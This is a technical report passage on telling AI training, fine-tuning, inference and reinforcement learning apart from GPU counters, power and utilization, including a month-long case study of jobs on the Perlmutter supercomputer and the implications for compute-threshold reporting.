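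Training software normally stores each layer's output during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, it can discard the outputs and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. If the forward pass is one unit of work and the backward pass is two, recomputation raises a training step from three units to four. The chip's counters include all four, but the standard formula for a model's training compute, six operations per weight per token, includes only three. In one case from Pedersen and colleagues, a video model trained on 256 GB200s, the software reported a utilization of 26% and the counters showed 34%. When the engineers added the recomputed work to the software's formula, it gave 33%. Anyone who sets a limit on training compute has to specify whether recomputation is included, since it can be a quarter of the total.

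The software's own figure can also be wrong. For a 288-GPU job in the same study, the software reported a utilization of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The software's formula was set up for lists of 2,048 numbers in parts of the model that actually worked with lists of 512. The corrected figure was 18%. In this case the counters were much closer to the corrected figure than the developer's report was, which is a good reason for an inspector to ask for both.

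Even with 8-bit arithmetic at full clock, the example comes to 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁶ at which the rescinded US order required a report. None of these errors would therefore change whether the run had to be reported. The same errors would put a run initially estimated at 7 × 10²⁵ over the threshold.

### Fine-tuning, small adapters and mixture-of-experts models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples. If it updates all the weights, each step has the same parts as in the original training, and the main difference is that the job is short. Vercellino and colleagues' 16-server runs lasted about 30 minutes. Judging by their epoch times (an epoch is one pass through the examples), training steps took only about half of that, and start-up and evaluation would account for the rest. An operator therefore sees far fewer repeated steps than in a run of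 several months, and a larger share of the job does not look like training.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the training step by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices called adapters. For the layer with 8,192 rows and columns described earlier, a typical adapter might consist of two matrices of 8,192 by 16, which together have 0.4% as many entries as the layer. The gradients that GPUs exchange for that layer shrink from 134 megabytes to about half a megabyte, and the optimizer step shrinks in proportion. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, instead of twice as much, because the software still has to pass the error back through every layer but no longer needs gradients for the frozen weights.

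In Go and colleagues' tests, LoRA lowered power and temperature and was more than ten times as efficient as full training. Three signs of training are weaker in a LoRA job: the gradient traffic, the memory-bound update and the long backward pass. Its counters can therefore resemble those of a server processing large batches of prompts.

The rhythm can persist with LoRA. Vercellino and colleagues used it in their Llama 2 runs, and power still swung strongly. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold, so the software divided them among the GPUs and kept them in the host computers' memory. Each GPU still had to collect every layer's weights in the forward and backward passes, although those weights never changed. A job like this also has heavy PCIe traffic, unlike a run that keeps its weights in GPU memory.

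*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which models AI's effect on the electricity grid, assumes that power swings early in a fine-tuning run and then steadies. It attributes this change to the falling learning rate, which is doubtful because the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the GPU does the same arithmetic whatever its value.

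A mixture-of-experts model goes through the full training step but does less arithmetic for its size. Each of its expert layers contains several sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts are often on different GPUs, so tokens must be sent over the links and back at each of these layers. In Go and colleagues' tests, ordinary models spent more than half of their kernel time on computation, while communication dominated in the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral. This was partly because the servers in the test clusters exchanged data at only 100 gigabits per second. When the team kept each token's experts within one server, training the largest Mixtral model became more than twice as efficient as in the best basic configuration.

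Tensor activity for the same model can vary widely with the network and the layout, so a low value doesn't rule out training. The repetition of steps is a more dependable sign. Guan and colleagues examined two successive steps of a mixture-of-experts model in production and found that the software ran the same functions with the same timing in both. The pattern is less regular in reinforcement learning, because much of the run consists of generating text, which is inference.

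## A language model answering requests, seen through the counters

Serving a language model is less regular than training one because requests arrive at unpredictable times and their prompts and answers differ in length. Most of the studies below used vLLM, an open-source serving program that handles this with continuous batching. After each decode step, which adds one token to each answer in progress, vLLM removes finished requests and admits new ones. The counters therefore show a changing mixture of decode and prefill, which processes prompts.

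### How many requests it takes to fill an H100

Prefill keeps the tensor cores busy because the GPU uses each weight it reads from memory for every token in the prompt. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) puts the prompt length at which prefill becomes compute-bound on an H100 at about 256 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text.

In decode, each request contributes only one token per step. For each token, the GPU uses a two-byte weight in one multiplication and one addition, so with B requests together the arithmetic intensity is

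operations per byte ≈ 2B ÷ 2 = B

The H100's balance point is 295 operations per byte, so the server has to decode about 295 requests together before arithmetic limits the speed. With 32 requests, the tensor cores can do useful work at most 11% of the time.

The number varies with the chip. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) gives 206 for the H200, and *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) gives 214 for the H100 NVL, a 94-gigabyte version of the H100. The number also varies with the model. If the weights are 4-bit but the arithmetic is still 16-bit, 74 requests are enough. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so each expert processes on average a sixteenth of the batch, and the expert weights would need a batch of about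 4,700 requests.

### The key-value cache

This calculation counts only the weights. The attention operation also relates each new token to all the earlier tokens in its conversation. For every earlier token, each layer uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the server stores in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read at every step.

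When a server handles a single request, the key-value cache adds little to the data the GPU reads for each token. Panigrahy and colleagues monitored a vLLM server running Mistral 7B on a GB10, and the GPU read nearly all of the model's 14.5 gigabytes of weights for each token. The cache for the 1,510 earlier tokens, at 128 kibibytes each, added only 0.2 gigabytes.

With 295 such requests on an 80-gigabyte H100, the caches would total 58 gigabytes, which just fits beside the weights. Each decode step would need 4.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic on the weights and 21.8 milliseconds to read the weights and caches from memory. The tensor cores would do useful work about a fifth of the time, even though this batch size should have kept them fully busy.

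Measurements are consistent with this. In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) ran Mistral 7B on an H100 with 64 gigabytes of memory and increased the batch from 4 requests to 258. The arithmetic intensity of attention stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 operations per byte, because arithmetic and cache reads grew in proportion. Attention's use of memory bandwidth rose from 28% to 92%. Over the whole decode phase, tensor activity averaged below 30% in every test, while memory reads ran at about 80% of the maximum. This version of the H100 has half the memory bandwidth of the standard one, which would probably show somewhat higher tensor activity.

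Simulations in *SPAD* (2025) showed exceptions at the extremes. Very short and very long prompts made prefill more dependent on memory bandwidth, and large batches made decode more dependent on arithmetic.

### Measured tensor and memory activity

Two other studies used different hardware. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) profiles Llama 3.1 70B on four A100s, and the table gives its figures for one typical matrix multiplication. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares an H100 with the L4, a much slower data-center GPU. The tensor core figures measure activity, except those from Siavashi and colleagues, which give throughput as a share of the peak.

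| Study | GPU | Model | Requests at once | Phase | Tensor cores | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A100 | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 and 32 | Prefill | Up to 93% | Up to 19% |
| Park and colleagues | A100 | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 and 32 | Decode | Up to 36% | Up to 64% |
| Siavashi and colleagues | H100 NVL | Four models, 8 to 32 billion weights | 1 to 8 | Prefill | 92% | – |
| Siavashi and colleagues | H100 NVL | Four models, 8 to 32 billion weights | 1 to 8 | Decode | 7.9% | 64% |
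| Recasens and colleagues | H100, 64 GB | Mistral 7B | Up to about 256 | Decode | Below 30% | About 80% |
| Panigrahy and colleagues | GB10 | Mistral 7B | 1 | Prefill | – | 46% |
| Panigrahy and colleagues | GB10 | Mistral 7B | 1 | Decode | – | 83% |
| *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* | H100 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | Decode | – | 27% |
| *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* | L4 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | Decode | – | 79% |

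The H100's 27% looks low. Reading the weights should take this chip about 4.5 milliseconds, but each step took 17. The GPU most likely spent much of the rest waiting for the host to launch the next kernel. These waits matter less on the L4, which takes much longer to read the weights. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on an H200. A kernel was running less than half of the time when answers were about 1,000 tokens long and the host launched every kernel separately. Low memory activity therefore doesn't rule out decode, particularly on a fast chip with a small model.

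Park et al. and Siavashi et al. used Nsight Compute, which leaves out the gaps between kernels. DCGM includes those gaps, so its averages for the same servers would be lower.

Padding can make tensor-core readings during decode greatly overstate the useful work. In Park and colleagues' measurements with 32 requests, the tensor cores were active 35% of the time but delivered only 12% of the chip's peak throughput, probably because of padding. For a single request on an H200, Ma and colleagues counted about eight executed operations per byte instead of one. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that padding on Hopper chips can be as much as 64-fold.

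This can mislead an analyst who compares the two activity fractions to decide whether a sample is compute-bound. Siavashi and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B with 32 requests, each with about 16,000 tokens of context. During the weight multiplications, the compute reading was 72% and the memory reading was 36%, so the sample would count as compute-bound. But at 32 operations per byte, that memory traffic corresponds to only about 5% of the chip's peak arithmetic.

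### Power during serving

Published power figures for decode vary widely. Ma and colleagues ran models of about 4 billion weights on an H200 rated at 700 watts and recorded 147 to 292 watts for single requests and for batches with short answers. With large batches and long answers, the models with ordinary attention drew close to 700 watts. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) reports that decode draws about 95% of the GPU's rated power with larger batches.

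Power doesn't differ consistently between prefill and decode. Park and colleagues found about the same power in both phases. *AIMeter* (2025), which used Llama 2 7B on an A800 (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market), reported a peak nearly 90 watts higher in prefill.

Load explains much of this. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 serving runs on A100s, H100s and H200s, with a power reading every 0.1 seconds. More requests, longer prompts and larger models all raised power until the GPU reached its limit. After that, more work only made users wait longer. Low power on a GPU that is always running something therefore suggests decode with a small batch. High power is harder to interpret because it can come from prefill, decode under heavy load or training.

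Clock speed gives a weak hint of what the GPU is doing. On an H200 limited to 600 watts, Ma and colleagues found that matrix multiplications ran at about 1,830 megahertz in decode and 1,500 to 1,600 in prefill, because prefill reached the power limit. Training lowers the clock for the same reason.

### Traffic through the day

Public services have busy and quiet hours, so the batch size grows and shrinks with demand. In *From Servers to Sites* (2026), measured GPU power closely tracked the number of active requests.

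Suppose an H100 running the model from the earlier Mistral example decodes 20 requests at a time at four in the morning and 200 in the afternoon, each with about 1,500 tokens of context. The maximum share of time its tensor cores can spend on useful work rises from about 5% to 18%. Memory activity can be close to its ceiling in both cases, as long as the gaps between kernels are short.

A daily and weekly cycle in tensor activity and power is therefore a good sign that GPUs are running inference for the public, and one reading a minute is enough to see it. Copies of a model on different servers would follow the same daily curve, but they wouldn't move together from second to second as GPUs in a training run do, because they answer different requests. The cycle is less useful for detecting inference without human users, such as processing a large archive of documents, or when a company fills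 the quiet hours with other work.

Vercellino and colleagues simulated a one-megawatt inference data center with request rates that varied by hour and weekday. Even when its servers were fully occupied, the facility drew at most 80% of its rated power, because individual servers rarely reached their maximum power.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Processing a long prompt can delay answers to other requests on the same GPU, so many services now process prompts on one machine and generate answers on another. The first machine sends the key-value cache it computed from the prompt to the second.

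Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs gives each GPU a cleaner counter pattern. According to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), prefill reaches peak memory bandwidth only briefly, while decode stays near the peak throughout. Decode machines become easier to recognise, but prefill machines become harder to tell from training machines because they continuously run something very close to training's forward pass.

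When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the traffic between them may help distinguish serving from training. The prefill GPU sends the key-value cache to the decode GPU. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up 320 kibibytes per token, so a 2,000-token prompt produces about 655 megabytes. If the network cards reach GPU memory over PCIe, as they usually do, the PCIe counters show mostly outgoing traffic on the prefill GPU and mostly incoming traffic on the decode GPU. In training, GPUs that combine gradients send and receive similar amounts.

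Park and colleagues moved decode to Tenstorrent chips, which decoded more tokens per watt and per dollar than A100s. The GPUs in such a system run only prefill, so an inspector who monitored just the GPUs would see high tensor activity and no decode.

The compute reading during prefill can be much lower, however, in the later turns of a conversation, because the server already has the cache for the earlier turns and processes only what is new. In one multiplication that Siavashi and colleagues measured, this lowered the reading from about 97% to 9%, close to the level of decode. More than 99% of the prompt was cached in that test, so an ordinary conversation would probably fall between those two readings.

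### Where inference resembles training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 NVL and compared their positions on the roofline with those of training runs that used 32-bit numbers. The arithmetic intensity of 101 configurations (35.3%) fell within the range for training.

| Kind of work | Configurations | Position relative to training | Likely reason |
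|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model prefill (GPT-2 in three sizes) | 115 | Almost exactly the same in 32-bit numbers | It is nearly the same computation as training's forward pass |
| Image recognition with convolutional networks | 95 | Enters the range as the batch grows | The network applies the same weights at many positions in every image |
| Language-model decode (GPT-2 in two sizes) | 30 | Stays memory-bound | The GPU has to read the key-value cache |
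| Image recognition with vision transformers | 19 | Inside the range with a single image | The model splits one image into many tokens |
| Models with other number formats | 18 | Moves as the format changes | Smaller numbers mean fewer bytes for the same operations |
| Forward pass of an image model on its own | 9 | The closest relative of training | It lacks only the backward pass and optimizer step |

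Training and inference overlap in arithmetic intensity, which is the ratio of operations to data moved. Adding the backward pass triples the operations in a step but also roughly triples the data moved, so the ratio changes little.

The 35.3% shouldn't be read as a false-alarm rate, because Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose borderline cases and their language models were small and old. An ordinary chat service spends most of its time on decode, which was the clearest exception in their test. Recasens and colleagues found that decode took most of the time in every configuration they tried. The share of time spent in training's range would probably be lower than 35% on a server that does both prefill and decode, but it could be close to 100% on a machine that does only prefill.

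An average over a minute adds another ambiguity. Take a server that spends 40% of a minute in prefill, with tensor activity at 0.93 and memory activity at 0.19, and the rest in decode, at 0.35 and 0.62. Its averages are

tensor activity: 0.40 × 0.93 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.58

memory activity: 0.40 × 0.19 + 0.60 × 0.62 = 0.45

A training job that alternates between matrix multiplications, memory-bound operations and waiting could produce the same pair. A single high average for tensor activity therefore shows that a GPU did a lot of matrix multiplication, which makes small-batch decode very unlikely, but it can't show whether the multiplications belonged to prefill or training. Low tensor activity is also ambiguous, since decode and a badly tuned training run can both produce it.

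Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor has to look at how readings change over time, as their classifier does. But inference can have a rhythm too. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started together, finished at similar times and were replaced together, so the power pattern repeated with a period close to the average response time. Power never fell to idle during steady serving, as it did when fine-tuning paused to save checkpoints. Irregular traffic from real users should blur this rhythm, though Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the workloads they did not test.

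### Reinforcement learning: mostly inference, by the clock

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and an ordinary training step makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next set of answers.

Generation takes up roughly half to nearly all of the time:

| Source | Setting | Share of time spent generating |
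|---|---|---|
| *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2025) | Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights | 47%, 46% and 54% |
| Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Shorter answers, then long reasoning | 49%, then 58% |
| Earlier studies that Gholipour and colleagues cite | Various | About 70%, 85% and over 90% |
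| *History Rhymes* (2025) | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens, code and mathematics | 84% and 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

The spread comes mainly from the length of the answers. The GPU has to decode an answer token by token, but it can process the finished answer in parallel when it updates the model.

The split between generating tokens and training on them can look very different when measured in operations or energy instead of time. Decoding a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six, so if the model trains once on everything it generates, the updates account for three quarters of the arithmetic. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives figures for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The GPUs that performed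 the updates accounted for 29% of the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning and 12% of the energy. A legal limit that counts operations would therefore mostly count work done by a small part of the cluster.

An observer monitoring only some of the GPUs would see different activity depending on how the developer divides the work. *CTRL* (2026) compares three arrangements: generation and updates on separate GPUs, on the same GPUs in turn, and on the same GPUs at the same time.

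If the generators run on separate GPUs, an observer of those GPUs would see ordinary inference. Morrison and colleagues describe Olmo 3's generators as functionally identical to a large inference service. Power draw wouldn't identify them, since they drew about 600 watts each, compared with 620 to 649 watts in the model's original training. Weight updates and idle time might. A public server loads its weights once, but a generator needs new ones after an update. For a 32-billion-weight model in 16-bit numbers, that means receiving about 64 gigabytes each time. If all the generators wait for the longest answer, their activity also falls towards the end of each round. *History Rhymes* reports that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Systems that don't wait, such as the one for Olmo 3, would show less of this decline.

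The generators don't have to be in the same data center. Because each copy of the model generates independently, *RLBoost* (2025) moves generation to spare GPUs that a cloud company can reclaim at short notice. A company that supplied only those GPUs would have no training step to detect.

The GPUs that update the model's weights train in short bursts between long waits. In Olmo 3's training, these GPUs were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts on average. In one-minute averages they could look like lightly used inference servers, but more frequent readings should show the bursts.

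If the same GPUs alternate between generation and updates, every chip eventually shows both patterns, but an inspector may have to wait. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation with a 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. A monitor that checks 30-second windows would correctly report inference for that whole round. If generation takes 85% of the time, ten spot checks at random moments have a 20% chance of missing the updates, and if it takes 95%, the chance is 60%. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem.

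The counters would be harder to interpret if decode and the update ran at the same time, as they do in *CTRL*. The update can use the tensor cores that decode leaves mostly free, so tensor and memory activity could both be high, with no clear alternation between them.

Generating synthetic training data is inference work that is completely separate from the training run. Before training Olmo 3, its developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD chips, to write examples and filter problems for later stages. The final training runs took about 1.5 million GPU-hours on H100s in Texas, though an H100 does considerably more work per hour than one of Frontier's chips. Counters on Frontier would have correctly shown inference, but only the developers' records could show that the output was for training another model.

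## A month of jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer

The operator of a shared supercomputer sees AI jobs mixed with climate models, chemistry codes and half-idle test runs. Cankur and colleagues studied such a mix on Perlmutter, a machine for open scientific research at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. The final version of their study, from 2026, covers 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025. The counters can't confirm which of these jobs were AI, but the results show how often ordinary scientific jobs use the parts of a GPU that people associate with AI.

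### Matching readings to jobs

Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU servers with four A100s each. Its monitoring software reads DCGM's counters every 10 seconds and records the time, the server and the GPU, but not the job. Cankur and colleagues matched readings to jobs using records from the scheduler, the program that assigns servers to users. These records list each job's servers and its start and end times. The scheduler gives every job whole servers, even if the job needs only one GPU, so a reading from a given server at a given time can belong to only one job.

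The analysis excludes jobs that lasted less than three minutes, jobs from staff accounts, and jobs whose GPU utilization averaged below 1%. Of the remaining jobs, 85% ran on a single server, for about 55 minutes on average. The queue rules cap every job at 48 hours, so a training run of several weeks would appear in these records as separate jobs.

### The arithmetic units each job used

For each job, Cankur and colleagues averaged the activity of each kind of arithmetic unit over the whole job and all its GPUs. They counted a kind of unit as used if its average exceeded 0.005 or the fifth percentile of all jobs, whichever was higher. An average of 0.005 is a low threshold, equal to 18 seconds of full activity per hour.

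| Units used | Jobs | Share of jobs | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% |
| Tensor cores and FP64 | 13,721 | 18% | 50% |
| FP32 only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% |
| Tensor cores only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% |
| Tensor cores and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% | 46% |
| Other combinations, or none | 16,665 | 22% | – |

Most jobs in the last row, at least 14,500, crossed no threshold at all. They had kernels running but did very little arithmetic.

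Tensor cores were active in 28% of all jobs, and about two thirds of those jobs also used the FP64 units. Most jobs with tensor activity on this machine were therefore probably not AI. The A100's tensor cores can multiply matrices of 64-bit numbers at twice the peak rate of the general FP64 units. NVIDIA's math libraries may use them automatically, so a physics simulation can show tensor activity even if the physicist didn't plan it.

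The jobs that used only tensor cores look most like AI, but Cankur and colleagues warn that some of them may have done a little FP64 work that fell below the threshold. Averaging over all of a job's GPUs makes this more likely, because if a job uses only one of its four GPUs, FP64 activity on that GPU has to reach 0.02 before the job counts as using FP64. Neural networks also do some FP32 arithmetic outside the tensor cores, so the group with tensor and FP32 activity probably contains AI jobs too. Together the two groups make up 9% of jobs, a rough guess at AI's share.

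### Uneven use of GPUs

Jobs that used only tensor cores had the lowest GPU utilization of any group in the table. Two measures of imbalance help explain why. The first compares a job's GPUs with one another in each minute and then averages over the job:

spatial imbalance = 1 − total utilization ÷ (number of GPUs × utilization of the busiest GPU)

A job that spreads its work evenly scores 0, and a job that uses one GPU out of four scores 0.75. The second measure follows each GPU over time:

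temporal imbalance = 1 − average utilization ÷ peak utilization

A GPU that peaks at 100% and averages 40% scores 0.6. Each job gets the score of its least steady GPU. The table shows each group's median, with the range of the middle half of jobs in brackets.

| Units used | Spatial imbalance | Temporal imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores only | 0.56 (0.36–0.75) | 0.40 (0.24–0.58) |
| Tensor cores and FP32 | 0.28 (0.10–0.74) | 0.25 (0.11–0.43) |
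| Tensor cores and FP64 | 0.14 (0.09–0.20) | 0.50 (0.45–0.54) |
| FP64 only | 0.18 (0.12–0.28) | 0.60 (0.53–0.73) |
| FP32 only | 0.11 | 0.42 (0.34–0.60) |

For tensor-only jobs, the 75th and 95th percentiles of spatial imbalance are both 0.75, the score of a job that uses only one of its four GPUs. At least a fifth of these jobs therefore probably used only one GPU. Their utilization, averaged over four GPUs, could not exceed 25%, which partly explains the group's low utilization. Across the whole data set, 12% of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs.

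The typical tensor-only job on Perlmutter was thus more like a small experiment, or a model running on one GPU, than a large training run, in which all the GPUs compute and wait together. The jobs with both tensor and FP32 activity match training better, because they were the steadiest group and had fairly high utilization, although about a quarter of them also seem to have used only one GPU.

To find large training runs, an operator could look for tensor activity spread evenly over many servers. Evenness alone is not enough, since most of the FP64 jobs were even too. Temporal imbalance doesn't capture the rhythm of training because it depends only on the average and the peak. Shuffling a job's readings would leave the score unchanged.

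### Why 81% of jobs counted as memory-bound

Cankur and colleagues also labelled each reading as memory-bound or compute-bound by comparing its estimated FP64 arithmetic intensity with the A100's balance point, about 6 operations per byte for the general FP64 units. They gave each job the label that most of its readings had. By this method, 88% of readings and 81% of jobs were memory-bound.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A reading with no FP64 activity has an FP64 intensity of zero, so it counts as memory-bound even if the tensor cores are fully busy. Cankur and colleagues don't mention excluding such readings. If they kept them, most AI training on Perlmutter would be in the memory-bound group, whatever limited its speed. They got similar proportions when they used the other arithmetic units instead, but that has the reverse problem, since an FP64 simulation has a tensor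 intensity of zero.

In *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues used one-second readings from the same machine in July 2024. They found that 62% of readings were memory-bound for FP64 alone, but only 46% were with a measure that combined all the arithmetic units. They had discarded every reading in which all the arithmetic counters were zero, because about 15% of readings in their tests were zero even under a steady load, for reasons they could not identify. This also removed moments when the GPU really was doing no arithmetic.

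The compute-bound label can be just as misleading, because the method can easily give it to a nearly idle GPU. Cankur and colleagues found that compute-bound jobs used less energy than memory-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours, and they point to the large amount of energy needed to move data. A simpler explanation is that many of the compute-bound jobs were nearly idle. The median temporal imbalance of compute-bound jobs was 0.89, which means the least steady GPU in the median job averaged only 11% of its own peak.

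### An attempt to label the AI jobs

The first version of the study, *Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter* (Cankur, Austin and Bhatele, 2025), used 345,154 jobs from August to December 2023 and compared machine-learning jobs with the rest. It counted a job as machine learning if the command that submitted it contained one of 18 keywords, such as "pytorch", "neural", "training" or "detection". The final version uses the newer data and drops the comparison. Cankur's doctoral thesis, *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026), includes the comparison, using the 2023 data.

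Keyword matching classified 2.62% of jobs as machine learning. Cankur acknowledges that the method can miss AI jobs and include others by mistake. For example, a job submitted as "train.sh" contains none of the keywords, while "deep_ocean.sh" contains "deep". The comparison seems to cover far fewer jobs than the full data set. The counts on the thesis's chart add up to 253 machine-learning jobs and 9,399 others, which gives the same 2.62%.

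The machine-learning jobs in this sample tended to have either high or low GPU utilization. Average utilization was at least 70% in 41% of them, compared with 4% of the other jobs, and below 10% in 30% of them, compared with 5% of the others. Cankur suggests that the low-utilization jobs consist of tuning and small experiments. The machine-learning jobs were also steadier, with temporal imbalance concentrated around 0.2, compared with about 0.9 for the others.

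High utilization is still a poor test for AI on this machine, because other jobs are so much more common. Of the 525 jobs with utilization of at least 70%, only 104, or 20%, were machine learning. These jobs accounted for 59% of the group's GPU-hours, because they were larger or longer. They used 14% of all GPU-hours in the sample. GPU-hours are therefore a better measure than job counts for an operator who cares about large training runs.

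The first version and the thesis also include a measure called burstiness, which comes closer to detecting a rhythm. It counts a rise in utilization of more than 15 percentage points between readings as a jump, then compares the spread of the intervals between jumps with their average length. A score of −1 means the jumps come at exactly equal intervals. Neither work gives separate scores for machine-learning jobs, and readings taken every 10 seconds would miss the rhythm of most training steps.

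### FP64 as a mark of scientific computing

Austin and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they ran programs whose purpose they knew and recorded the same counters.

| Program | Purpose | Units with reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| MILC | Simulating subatomic particles | FP32, FP64, tensor cores |
| BerkeleyGW, Epsilon part | Calculating the electronic structure of materials | FP64, tensor cores |
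| BerkeleyGW, Sigma part | Calculating the electronic structure of materials | FP64 |
| LAMMPS | Simulating the movement of molecules | FP32, FP64 |
| DeepCAM | Training a neural network on climate data | FP16, FP32, tensor cores |

DeepCAM was the only program without FP64 activity and the only one that trained a neural network. One AI program is a small sample, but the result is consistent with simulations needing higher precision than neural networks. Sustained FP64 activity is therefore good evidence that a job is not AI, or at least not only AI, since some research jobs run a simulation and train a model on its output. Brief activity is weaker evidence, because a training job that spent 18 seconds of every hour on FP64 arithmetic could land in the same group as the simulations that use tensor cores.

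The absence of FP64 activity is weaker evidence, since 6% of the jobs on Perlmutter used only the FP32 units and many more did little arithmetic at all. Power and temperature don't help much with this question because both closely tracked SM activity across jobs, so they mostly show how busy a GPU is.

Tensor activity is harder to interpret because the main reading doesn't give the number format. Austin and colleagues estimated that the tensor cores performed 30% of all floating-point operations on Perlmutter, and attributed nearly all of this to 64-bit simulations. One reason they gave was that the general FP16 units were almost idle. This is weak evidence because those units can be idle while the tensor cores train a model in 16-bit numbers.

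A small mistake about the precision of the tensor work would change the result a lot. An A100's tensor cores can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones, so the same tensor activity represents 16 times as many operations when the work is 16-bit. If a tenth of the tensor activity had come from 16-bit AI work, that work would have made up about a third of all operations on the machine. An operator could tell the two apart by recording DCGM's separate tensor readings for 16-bit and 64-bit work on chips that support them.

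### Emulating double precision

New software could weaken the FP64 clue. Xu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores Through Extensions* that AI has pushed chip designers towards low-precision formats. Tensor cores multiply matrices in those formats far faster than in FP64, so programmers have turned to emulation, which builds a 64-bit result from many low-precision multiplications.

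The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, resembles long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a person can split each number into two-digit parts, do four small multiplications and add the results with the right number of zeros. The scheme does the same with binary numbers. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so it splits into eight parts of up to 7 bits, and a full product takes up to 64 small multiplications.

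NVIDIA has added this method to cuBLAS, its standard matrix multiplication library. The library can automatically use 8-bit integer tensor operations on Blackwell chips and fall back to native FP64 arithmetic. Bayraktar (2025) said in a talk that the method was also coming to older chips, including the A100's generation. NVIDIA's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST* describes a version for quantum chemistry but advises developers to run their own benchmarks first.

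Counters record an emulated multiplication as integer tensor activity, which a neural network using 8-bit integers could also produce. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) instead uses tensor operations on 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format designed for AI, and replaces the remaining FP64 instructions with integer ones. A program that only multiplied matrices this way would show no FP64 activity.

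Most of Perlmutter's simulations would still be recognisable, though. Emulation in these libraries applies to matrix multiplication, and 44% of jobs probably do little of that, since they used the FP64 units with almost no tensor activity. The 18% that used both kinds of unit would also keep much of their FP64 reading, because it excludes tensor-core work. The operator would mainly lose the ability to recognise 64-bit work inside the tensor cores.

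Changes in hardware may matter more. NVIDIA's B300 can do only about 1.3 trillion FP64 operations per second, compared with about 37 trillion for the B200 and 9.7 trillion for the general units of the much older A100. Laboratories that buy such chips have a strong reason to emulate FP64 where they can. But any remaining FP64 work would keep the B300's few FP64 units busy for much longer. A simulation with an FP64 activity of 0.03 on a B200 could show more than 0.8 on a B300, which would make it easier to recognise. For now, FP64 activity is becoming a weaker clue for programs dominated by matrix multiplication, but not for other programs.

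### Other measurements and other clusters

A second study of Perlmutter shows how much such results depend on definitions. In *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads*, Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) examined 118,276 jobs from July 2024. They found that 63% of jobs reached a GPU utilization of at least 75% and most had no significant temporal imbalance. Both findings seem to contradict those of Cankur and colleagues.

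The utilization figure is each job's peak, however, so a job that is busy for a single 10-second reading can qualify. The imbalance score combines three measures of fluctuation, each rescaled so that the most extreme job in the data set scores 1. One of them, the standard deviation of utilization divided by its mean, is 1 for a GPU that is fully busy half the time and idle otherwise, and about 10 for a GPU that is busy 1% of the time. If the second GPU were the most extreme case, the first would score 0.1 on this component but 0.5 on Cankur and colleagues' measure. A threshold from one study therefore can't be applied to the other, even on the same machine.

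The two studies found a similar mix of jobs. In July 2024, 80% of jobs used one server and 78% finished within an hour. Jobs longer than 12 hours made up 2.6% of the total but used 27% of the server time, so any serious training would probably be among them.

A commercial cloud that rents GPUs mainly to AI companies would have a very different mix, with longer jobs and little FP64 work. The share of AI jobs affects how reliably a test can identify them. Suppose a test for tensor activity without FP64 flags 90% of AI jobs and 5% of other jobs. At a laboratory where 5% of jobs are AI, only about half of the flagged jobs would be AI, compared with over 99% at a cloud company where 90% of jobs are AI. But the cloud company would learn little from the test, because it already expects most of its jobs to be AI. It would find it harder to tell training from inference, and FP64 activity wouldn't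 help because neither normally uses FP64.

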